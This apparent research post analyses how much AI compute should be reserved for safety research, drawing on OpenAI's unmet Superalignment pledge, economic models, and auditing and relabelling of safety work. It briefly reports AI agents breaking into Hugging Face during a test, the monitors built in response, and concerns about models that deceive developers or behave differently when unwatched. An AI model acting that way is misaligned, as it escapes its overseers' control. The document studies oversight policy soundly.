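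The pledge was a share of the July 2023 fleet, whereas the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's compute while the team existed. If that compute grew steadily at threefold a year, it averaged about 1.6 times its starting level over the team's ten months, so 1 to 2 percent of it would be roughly 1.6 to 3.3 percent of the July 2023 fleet. The team would have been well short even of the 5 percent reading, but at or above the 1 or 2 percent in the most delayed schedule that Kahn's source described. If the four people were counting chips rather than processing power, old chips would lower these figures.

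Leike complained to Murati about the shortage. According to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's letter to the senators, unless she and OpenAI were referring to different promises. A company growing this fast could surely have provided five percent of its 2023 compute each year. Murati's reported answer makes more sense if she understood the pledge as a full 20 percent, starting immediately.

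Leike told the magazine that the Superalignment effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, the pledge helped OpenAI keep staff before the company had delivered any of the compute.

The Fortune and New Yorker accounts agree, but they may not be independent. The team was small, and both publications could have talked to some of the same people, most of whom had reason to be unhappy with the company. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker article, reports that a company representative seemed confused by a request to interview researchers working on existential safety and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither remark shows how much compute the company's safety work received in total. OpenAI could answer that question from its own usage records, as Anthropic did when it estimated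 its share at 6 percent for one week in July.

### Testimony and company statements in 2026

OpenAI's safety record came up again in May 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team that studied AGI risks and was separate from Superalignment, testified that the company became more focused on products while she was there. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve both teams, though Fortune had reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024. Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products need a lot of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

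Two percent of OpenAI's 2025 capacity is 38 megawatts, almost as much as 20 percent of its 2023 capacity. A safety team might therefore do as well with a small share of a company that sells successful products as with a large share of one that doesn't. This argument works if safety research needs a fixed amount of compute, but it is weaker if the research has to keep up with the capabilities of new models, because the compute used for those models grows too.

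Several OpenAI witnesses, including the company's "chief futurist", rejected Musk's claim that it had given up its safety commitments for profit (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The case was about the charity and its mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether the Superalignment team received the compute it was promised.

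OpenAI published a different 20 percent figure in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that its new system for monitoring models uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The post doesn't specify what share of all compute is monitored. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead.

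Monitoring a model for break-ins is part of operating it, and nobody in 2023 would have called it superintelligence alignment research. It would still fit under "safety efforts across the entire company". In the table's fourth year, 20 percent of the July 2023 fleet is 0.7 percent of OpenAI's total compute. If OpenAI monitored just 4 percent of its compute at a 20 percent overhead, the monitoring would use 0.8 percent, so the company could meet the more generous reading of its pledge for that year without running any alignment experiments.

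In the same post OpenAI said it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but it didn't specify a share of its compute. Its chief scientist has since argued for a different kind of rule in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which calls for widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue scaling, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also writes that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. His examples are training on human feedback, which was key to the early AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible with reasoning models. If most alignment work is like this, even a well-intentioned company would have trouble separating out 20 percent of its compute for it.

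At the end of November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They also argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Which faults a public program would share

The pledge had six design faults: the 20 percent applied to a fixed amount of compute, there was no schedule, no clearly named recipient, no hardware standard and no reporting requirement, and nobody had the right to enforce it. Public budgeting corrects some of these almost automatically.

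A public program can avoid a frozen base by reserving a percentage of each year's budget, which resets the base every year. A fixed sum, or a fixed number of machines in a computing center that keeps expanding, would shrink as a share of the total, as OpenAI's pledge did.

US appropriations also expire, so an agency that kept postponing its safety grants would risk losing the funds, a risk OpenAI did not face when it waited. But government announcements are often as vague as OpenAI's. The White House gave no time period for its $5 billion Genesis pledge, and the British Treasury gave none for its £120 million for AISI.

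Congress can name the recipient, as it does when it assigns money to CAISI. Naming one is harder when the share is taken from a whole government's AI research. If a single safety share covered the 15 or more agencies in the Genesis Mission, each agency could point to the others' safety work, much as OpenAI pointed to its other teams.

Like OpenAI's pledge, a public program's commitment would lack a hardware standard unless its drafters wrote one. Suppose a government center runs equal numbers of old and new chips, and a new chip does three times as much work per hour. A safety team with 20 percent of the GPU-hours, all on the old chips, gets only 10 percent of the center's processing power. The team's place in the queue matters too, because a rule about shares of machine time wouldn't by itself give an urgent experiment priority.

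Federal agencies have to account for their money, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits spending for Congress. But financial accounts don't show which jobs ran on which chips, so a state AGI project could report every dollar correctly and Congress still couldn't tell whether the alignment team had used its share of the compute. The project would need to log compute usage and let someone outside the project check the log, which secrecy would make difficult.

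A public program's clearest advantage is enforcement. Congress decides what a federal program gets each year, whereas the senators who wrote to Altman could ask about OpenAI's compute, but their letter didn't oblige the company to provide any. A private company's promises can also be enforceable. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that state attorneys general secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured, covering decisions such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model. No official had similar power to enforce the 20 percent pledge.

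The researchers might be no better off in a government laboratory. Leike had to take his complaint to Murati, one of the executives involved in refusing his team's requests. An alignment team in a state AGI project would be in the same position if it had to appeal to the director who gave its chips to another group.

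## Working out how large the share should be

Most of the proposals give a number without calculating it. The right share depends on how fast safety research reduces risk and how quickly its returns fall as it grows. It also depends on what the chips reserved for safety would otherwise have produced, whether that is service to customers or a better model. If safety work also speeds up capability research, it brings dangerous systems closer, but reserving compute for it slows progress less.

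### A lab with three uses for its chips

The most detailed attempt to put these together is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan models one AI lab during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can take over the lab's coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts. At "full speed", the baseline for every comparison, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

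A regulator then moves compute into safety to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must keep the loss of service to customers within a budget and cannot delay any stage of AI progress by more than 12 months. The limit on delay represents the threat of a rival catching up.

Capability advances at this pace:

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

*K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. φ is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models do research faster. The elasticity ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it at one half, so the pace follows the square root of compute. If the lab halves its research share, the pace falls to about 71 percent of what it was. The takeoff then lasts 22.1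 months instead of the 18 it would take at full speed. It would last about 25.5 months if compute weren't growing, but the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the hazard, or the risk of catastrophe at a given moment:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

The *h* term is the risk of keeping a model of a given capability for another month, and *k* is the risk of each step up in capability, however fast the lab takes it. A slower lab takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to *h*. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion from then on. At the 5 percent share, about eight months of safety research halves all future hazard.

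Returns to safety compute fall quickly. Gan assumes that half of the learning at a 5 percent share would happen with no dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Compared with a 5 percent share, learning is 1.5 times as fast at 20 percent and 1.8 times as fast at a third.

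Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. That figure is an assumption borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research by judgment, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75 percent to 40. The model therefore shows what share makes sense for somebody who already believes those numbers, not how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works. Gan also runs it with a starting risk of 25 percent, and more briefly with 10 and 5 percent, which are closer to the medians in surveys.

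### Taking the compute from customers or from research

The extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, new models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less use of existing ones. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or three to four days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before the dangerous stages, so a point taken from research cuts about 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

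But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the extra compute they would get after the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can give them those chips. Gan finds that the best source of safety compute depends on what share of total compute customers would have at that point. If it is above 63.5 percent, it is better to take the safety compute from customers now, but if it is below that, some should come from capability research as well.

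In the main case, customers end up with 95 percent, so the reserved share should come out of their allocation. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving customers, perhaps because the lab had built them into training clusters, customers would stay at 45 percent and research should contribute to it.

The 63.5 percent figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the setting for how quickly additional service loses value to customers, which Gan describes as a choice and not an estimate. Two other settings in the paper give thresholds of 43 percent and 240 percent, and the higher one would mean that research should be worthwhile in every case.

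### Spending early

If customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, the lab can keep a constant 14.8 percent of its compute in safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss of service, the risk falls further if the lab uses the safety compute early. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, then lowers the share in steps, back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule reduces the risk to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent.

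A much simpler schedule does nearly as well. The lab puts 26 percent into safety for the first 30 percent of the capability gain and 5 percent after that, which leaves a risk of 52 percent. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than a percentage point compared with the best customer-funded schedule, so at this budget the timing of safety spending matters more than who pays for it.

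Early spending works better in the model because the knowledge gained reduces every later risk, and little risk remains near the end. Customers also lose less from early spending, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker AI models at that point.

This is an argument against the rising minimum, and against ptd's proposal to reach 25 percent shortly before AI outperforms the experts, but it depends on some debatable assumptions. In the main version of the model, a month of safety research at a given share is as productive at the beginning as at the end, even though the lab has eight times as much compute by then and far better models. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the takeoff period for late spending to be better. Some people expect such an increase, either because the most useful experiments need powerful models or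 because AI systems will do the research. OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher relied on a version of this idea. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, which favors early spending as well.

A law is more likely to set one constant share than a schedule with twelve steps, and its drafters won't know how well safety research will work. Gan uses 13 versions of the model to test how much that ignorance matters. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share a fully informed regulator could pick.

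The gap is much larger when safety work does advance capability. If a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent budget. Safety work then delays models less, so the share the regulator set is too low. A real regulator might not find this out in time, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

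A constant share can be close to the best available and still reduce risk very little. If safety research were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the share chosen in advance would lower the risk only from 98 to 97 percent.

### A project with few customers

Gan's main case fits a company with a popular product. A state AGI project might serve only a few government offices, which changes where the compute for extra safety work should come from. Gan finds that it should come from capability research once that research takes more than 64 percent of the compute, no matter how much compute customers could use later. When research has 95 percent of the compute, giving up one percentage point would delay it by about 0.06 months, or less than two days, according to the paper's formula.

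Some companies may already be past 64 percent. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so Gan can't rule out that the research share is below 64 percent. Estimates for OpenAI put research and development at about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

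A project with no customers has no service to lose while it is under way, so the 12-month deadline becomes the main limit on the safety share. A project that began with 95 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety could raise safety to about 85 percent and still meet the deadline. The 85 percent figure is too uncertain to be a recommendation, since the square-root formulas are guesses and no lab has ever worked this way. But it suggests that the right share for a state project depends mostly on how much delay the government will accept.

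### How much a country should spend

Gan takes the lab's compute as given and asks how to divide it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of national income should go to reducing that risk. He compares the cost of prevention with the value of the lives it would save, much as economists did for Covid-19.

The main case makes these assumptions:

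- Without any spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, after about ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about what US agencies use when they set safety rules.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent. The best level is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk in those is small and spending does little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than the federal government spends on all research.

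These results look too high, because the equation seems to compare ten years of benefits with one year of costs. By Jones's figures, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent a year for a decade would cost 158 percent of a year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. With all ten years of costs included, the equation gives zero for a 1 percent risk, about 8 percent of GDP a year for a 5 percent risk, and about 16 percent for a 10 percent risk. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well.

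The case for heavy spending therefore still holds for people who think the risk is much higher than 1 percent. Many AI researchers do, and their median estimate in a survey that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that society should be willing to give up a large amount, at least 10 percent of consumption every year forever, even if the risk is near 1 percent. But their estimate assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, which safety research can't guarantee.

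Neither estimate translates into a share of an AI budget. A third of the $5 billion Genesis pledge is about 0.006 percent of one year's GDP, so if these economists are roughly right about the benefits, the percentage reserved matters far less than the size of the budget it is taken from. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would work like a percentage share, but no one would have to add up "AI research" spending program by program.

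### Whether people or chips are the tighter limit

In all of these models, more spending on safety reduces risk somewhat, at least until returns run out. A common objection is that the field has too few able researchers or good projects to absorb the money.

Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at the large private funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that staff looking for missed opportunities in technical safety had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding, and that a shortage of grantmakers had also held the program back. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, soon to be over $1 billion.

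A third of the Genesis pledge, spread over five years, would be on the same scale as all of those grants. A federal agency would have to hire people who could judge the proposals, probably from the same small group. But Hazell describes grantmakers creating new projects, for example by recruiting founders for organizations that don't exist yet. That takes time, and a budget that tripled in one year would probably pay for a lot of mediocre work.

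The reply is that AI agents now do much of the work that researchers used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, where AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

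If agents supply the labor, compute becomes the scarcer input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which research progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If agents multiply a safety team's labor by ten and its compute stays the same, progress rises only about 3.5-fold, but each additional chip also adds about 3.5 times as much progress as before. A July note from METR (2026) contains a guess that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double overall progress, which is almost exactly what the formula gives.

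Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to keep its faster researchers busy, and that AI itself therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's estimate is 80 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck so far. Both could be right, since a company that can keep adding research chips may never notice that chips limit its research. A safety team that couldn't get more chips would notice quickly, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

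Running agents also takes compute. AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, twice as much as safety work, according to EconoTimes. A safety team that used agents to make up for a shortage of people would need more chips to run the agents and more for their experiments.

The reply is strong for compute but only partly answers the objection. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and much of alignment research is hard to specify. An agent can try fifty ways of making a model faster and measure each one, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would still behave well when it was sure nobody was watching. People have to choose the questions and decide whether to believe the agents' answers, and few people can yet do this well. The shortage is therefore a better argument against reserving a third of a grant budget than against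 reserving a third of a computing center.

The case for spending early is also weaker for a new public program. In Gan's model, a safety team can make good use of a third of the lab's compute on the first day, but researchers in a new program would still be designing their experiments. To spend as early as the model recommends, a government would have to recruit and train researchers well before the takeoff period began.

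### One third, one quarter and one fifth

The table applies Gan's formulas to the three popular fractions, each taken as a constant share of all compute. In the customer-funded columns, capability research keeps its 50 percent. The other two columns describe a state project with no customers, which starts with 95 percent in capability research and 5 percent in safety. The 18-month takeoff period and 75 percent risk are the same in both cases.

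| Safety share of all compute | Risk if customers pay | Service customers lose | Risk with no customers | Delay with no customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0 months |
| 20% | 51% | 18% | 48% | 1.0 month |
| 25% | 46% | 25% | 41% | 1.4 months |
| 33% | 39% | 39% | 32% | 2.0 months |

No single share is clearly best. When the compute comes from customers, each of the first 15 percentage points added to the safety share reduces the risk by about 1.6 points. Between a quarter and a third, each added point reduces it by only about 0.8 points and takes more service away from customers than the earlier ones did. Once the safety share passes about 28 percent, customers have so little compute left that Gan finds it better to start slowing capability research than to take only from them. A company could reasonably reserve a quarter of its compute for safety by taking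 it from customers alone, but not a third.

A flat one-fifth share also looks wasteful compared with the early schedule. Both leave a risk of 51 percent, but the flat share reduces service to customers by 18 percent and the early schedule by 11.5 percent.

The fractions are closer than they seem because they are shares of different totals. Bengio and colleagues wanted a third of R&D budgets, not of everything a company spends. In Gan's lab, if the extra compute for safety comes from customers, capability research keeps 50 percent of the total, so safety reaches a third of R&D at 25 percent. If it comes from capability research, safety reaches a third of R&D at about 18 percent of the total. The 2023 paper's third is therefore roughly a quarter or a fifth of all compute, depending on which use gives it up.

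A state project without customers uses all its compute for R&D, so a third of its R&D compute is a third of its total compute. The two-month delay is much shorter than the seven months in the earlier comparison of two countries because in Gan's model compute doubles every six months instead of every year, the project already devotes 5 percent to safety, and its progress depends on all the research it has accumulated, not just on its current compute. A government that believed the 75 percent figure would readily accept a two-month delay to cut the risk by more than half, and would have trouble explaining why it had reserved no more than a third.

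For someone who starts from a 10 percent risk, the choice of fraction matters less. If the compute is taken from customer service, reserving a fifth leaves a risk of about 5.3 percent and reserving a third leaves about 3.7 percent, but the loss of service more than doubles. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, none of the three fractions would reduce the risk much. The model gives a fairly strong reason to reserve well over 5 percent, provided that safety research works, but only a weak reason to choose a third over a quarter.

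## Deciding what counts as safety research, and auditing the count

The definition of safety research can change a reported share more than the choice between a quarter and a third does. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute, misuse classifiers take another 4 percent, and capability research takes 64 percent. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent of its total compute, or about 6 percent of its research compute. If it also counted the classifiers as safety research, the share of research compute would be 11 percent.

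Anyone drafting a reserved share has to define both the work that counts as safety research (the numerator) and the total budget or compute it is measured against (the base). The base is mostly bookkeeping, but the numerator is harder to define because a lot of research makes AI both safer and more capable.

### Work that serves both ends

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. It is alignment research by almost any definition, since it makes the model do what its users intend. It also made language models much better products, so a company with no interest in safety would still have paid for it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those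 of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Even interpretability research, which studies models without changing them, can help people build better ones. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year a group led by Stanford researchers used the same ability as a test while designing a faster kind of language model. The Anthropic work was safety research when the company paid for it, and no auditor could have known that it would help someone design a new architecture.

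An evaluation's purpose can change even more quickly. A government can use a set of hacking tasks to measure how dangerous a model is. If software can grade the tasks, the developer can also train the model on them, which will make it better at hacking. Both uses involve the same tasks and grading code.

So neither a researcher's intentions nor the code of a single experiment settles whether the work counts as safety research. An auditor could instead judge the work by what it achieved, but that has problems too.

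### Safety tests that better models pass anyway

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect progress on safety in particular. For dozens of language models, it combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. It then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

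"Safetywashing" found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment. A developer could train a bigger model, do nothing else, and report progress on safety. The paper's title is its term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

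On other benchmarks, more capable models weren't reliably better at refusing harmful requests when users tried to trick them, or at avoiding flattery. They also scored higher on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a lower score is safer.

The paper suggests using a reserved share for problems that don't shrink as models improve, since developers will work on the others anyway. That is sensible for choosing research topics but doesn't work well as an accounting rule. A correlation across models can't show whether a particular experiment helped capabilities, and most safety research doesn't produce a benchmark score. A property that improves with capability can also still matter. People would rather have a truthful model than an untruthful one, however the developer achieved it.

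The models in the study are now very old, and the strength of each correlation may have changed. The people who design compute rules in 2026 have mostly given up on measuring what each project contributes, and instead try to write definitions that work without that measurement.

### Over-count, publish, or ask a panel

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capability work for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit it. The definition is meant to meet three conditions: restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so when companies redescribe their work to get around it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

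A definition that counted everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one that leaves companies free to use compute for improving safety and for selling access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. But they would much rather count harmless work as capability work than let real capability work go uncounted. They also ignore activities that use very little compute. They suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if experts can't agree on what qualifies.

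This bias makes sense for a cap on capability research. A reserved safety share needs a second boundary, because some work, such as serving customers, is neither capability research nor safety research. The cautious choice there is to exclude doubtful work from the safety share. Training on human feedback would then count toward the cap but not the safety share.

Like Larsen and Dean's rule, this one is hard to game but discourages safety research that also makes models more useful. Over time, a funder using it might spend its safety share on work that no developer wants to adopt.

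Lifland and colleagues pair a 25 percent minimum with a publication rule, which avoids the question of purpose by giving competitors whatever a company learns on the reserved compute. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

The proposal would start the minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. Auditors would approve some redactions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could request others case by case, while the auditors, who would see the full records, made sure that any capability progress was published. The government would adjust these rules until they seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research, and only then raise the minimum toward 25 percent.

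Publication also changes which experiments people run. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company might keep its best code and methods out of the reserved experiments to avoid leaking them. The safety team would then study a model that differs from the one the company builds. Answering some of the most important questions, such as whether the newest model is deceiving its developers, may require the material that the company wants to keep secret.

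They consider another version competitive with this one. Auditors would check that the compute was going to safety research, estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its main models, and raise or lower the minimum accordingly. Auditors would then have to judge the purpose of the research, which publication was meant to avoid. Even with publication, they assume that a 25 percent safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also tests this ratio of one fifth.

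The AI Futures Project has proposed a much stronger kind of openness, called "total research transparency", for an agreement between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Governments would look at the research and discuss which parts to ban. Nobody could then hide capability work under a safety label. But a government would have to accept far more under this proposal than under a reserved share, and one willing to agree to it would have less need for the share.

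A grant agency would probably publish a list of approved topics, ask experts to review each proposal, and count the grants it made. This works reasonably well when there are few projects. Britain's Alignment Project supports about 60, so several people can read each proposal and follow up on the results. Experts can also recognize when a proposal meets a written definition of safety research but has only a weak connection to safety.

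The list of topics needs frequent revision. A list from 2022 would have left out monitoring models' written reasoning, a method that labs now use. Broad topics make the list less useful, because "robustness" could cover almost any work that makes a product more reliable. The panel's weakness is that many of the people qualified to sit on it work for AI companies, used to, or hope to receive the grants.

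A panel can't read every job on a large cluster, but it could judge types of work. To measure how much of its research AI does, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A panel could decide in a few weeks which of 378 types of work count as safety research, and software could assign individual jobs to those types.

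A panel seems the best of the three methods for grants. For compute, I expect the publication rule to work only where most of the research can be public. Elsewhere, a program probably has to err toward classifying projects as capability work and accept losing some useful ones. All three methods depend on accurate records of what the chips did.

### From job logs to an audited share

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are easier to verify than ideas because they are large, expensive and countable. Verified compute allocation disclosure, which Larsen and Dean describe as a sequence of steps, is meant to extend verification from the number of chips to how they are used.

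The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the datasets. It also records which agent started the job and which other jobs and agents the job started, because one AI agent can launch hundreds of experiments that no person requested individually. For work that serves customers, the log records whether any output is later used in training. The log omits the transcripts of customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep, so auditors know less about customer work.

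Next the company converts the hours to one unit, such as the equivalent of an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion rate can greatly change safety's share. Suppose a safety team uses 10,000 hours on H100s while the capability teams use 40,000 hours on a newer chip, which gives safety 20 percent of the raw hours. If the newer chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour, safety's share is 9 percent, and if it does four times as much, the share is 6 percent. Both rates could be reasonable, since a chip's advantage varies with the task. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the rates they use.

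AI systems and people then classify the jobs, putting mixed work in the capability category. The company estimates its idle compute separately, including spare chips and new racks that aren't yet running. In the imaginary company's disclosure, 66 percent counts as capability research before any cap, with 64 percent for the research itself and 2 percent for customer service that feeds into training.

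The company would publish its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve along with the shares. Larger projects would be more likely to appear in the random sample of about 30 non-capability projects. If 10 percent of the compute in that category didn't belong there, a sample of 30 would include at least one misplaced project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent didn't belong, the chance would be about 45 percent in one report, but misplaced projects would almost certainly appear over a year of fortnightly reports. Readers would still have to recognize misplaced projects from their descriptions.

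Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their numbers through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this job into checking that the compute the auditor can see went where the company claims, and checking that the company has no other compute. Good logs help only with the first. For the second, the auditor needs an inventory of every chip the company owns or rents, and some way to confirm that the inventory is complete.

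Executives could misreport the count deliberately, or staff could mislead them. People under pressure to reach a number may also resolve every doubtful case in the direction that helps them reach it, without thinking of this as cheating. Larsen and Dean consider their basic process too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade the process. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown.

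Whether that is accurate enough depends on the rule. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than it reported. A company that reported 25 percent for safety might be using 19 percent. But the error would be larger than the 4 percent the imaginary company uses for non-capability research, so the audit couldn't confirm that such a small safety share existed. The 6 percent is also an estimate for a system that no company has yet put through a hostile test.

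Outside reviewers have had some access to a frontier lab. Chan and Huamani reported that METR's study of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens. But Anthropic supplied the data for the study, and a compute auditor would need to find out what a company had left out.

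Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that AI labs had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors with a permanent place inside the companies could also trace how chips are used, though that is a different task from monitoring model safety.

### What Anthropic's 6 percent includes

Anthropic's estimate for July 13 to 20 comes closest to a real disclosure so far. It gives safety's share of research compute, so if research used 70 percent of Anthropic's chips, safety's share of total compute would be about 4 percent.

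Anthropic describes its 6 percent figure as conservative, according to IT之家. The figure excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs safety classifiers. This is close to the cautious boundary that follows from Westover and Sheffield's approach. Some of what Anthropic excluded may be valuable safety work, so the figure could be well above 6 percent under a broader definition.

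Anthropic also argues that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't measure its whole effort on safety. This is fair, since a team that reads transcripts or works on theory may have many people but use few chips. The argument is also convenient for a company whose share is low, and OpenAI's Superalignment researchers, who kept asking for more chips, would probably have disagreed with it.

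A single week is a poor sample. If a large training run doubled research compute the following week and the safety team's usage stayed the same, the team's share would drop from 6 percent to 3. An annual average would be much more informative.

News outlets disagree about what the 12 percent figure in the same release measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 reports it as safety's share of AI-driven research. Only IT之家's reading concerns safety, and it would mean that safety's share of Anthropic's AI-driven research was twice its share of the company's research overall.

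Anthropic calls these measurements prototypes, and comparing labs would require a common method. When it published the numbers, Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor them, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Until those evaluators start, the 6 percent figure is based only on Anthropic's own classification.

### Reaching 25 percent by relabelling

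Suppose a lab uses 1 million GPU-hours a week for research and counts 60,000 of them as safety, under a strict definition like Anthropic's. A new law then requires that 25 percent of research compute go to safety. The lab changes none of its experiments, but it reviews which of them it counts as safety. The hours below are invented.

| Work counted as safety | GPU-hours added | Reported share |
| --- | --- | --- |
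| Safety research, strictly defined | 60,000 | 6% |
| Human-feedback training for the next model | 90,000 | 15% |
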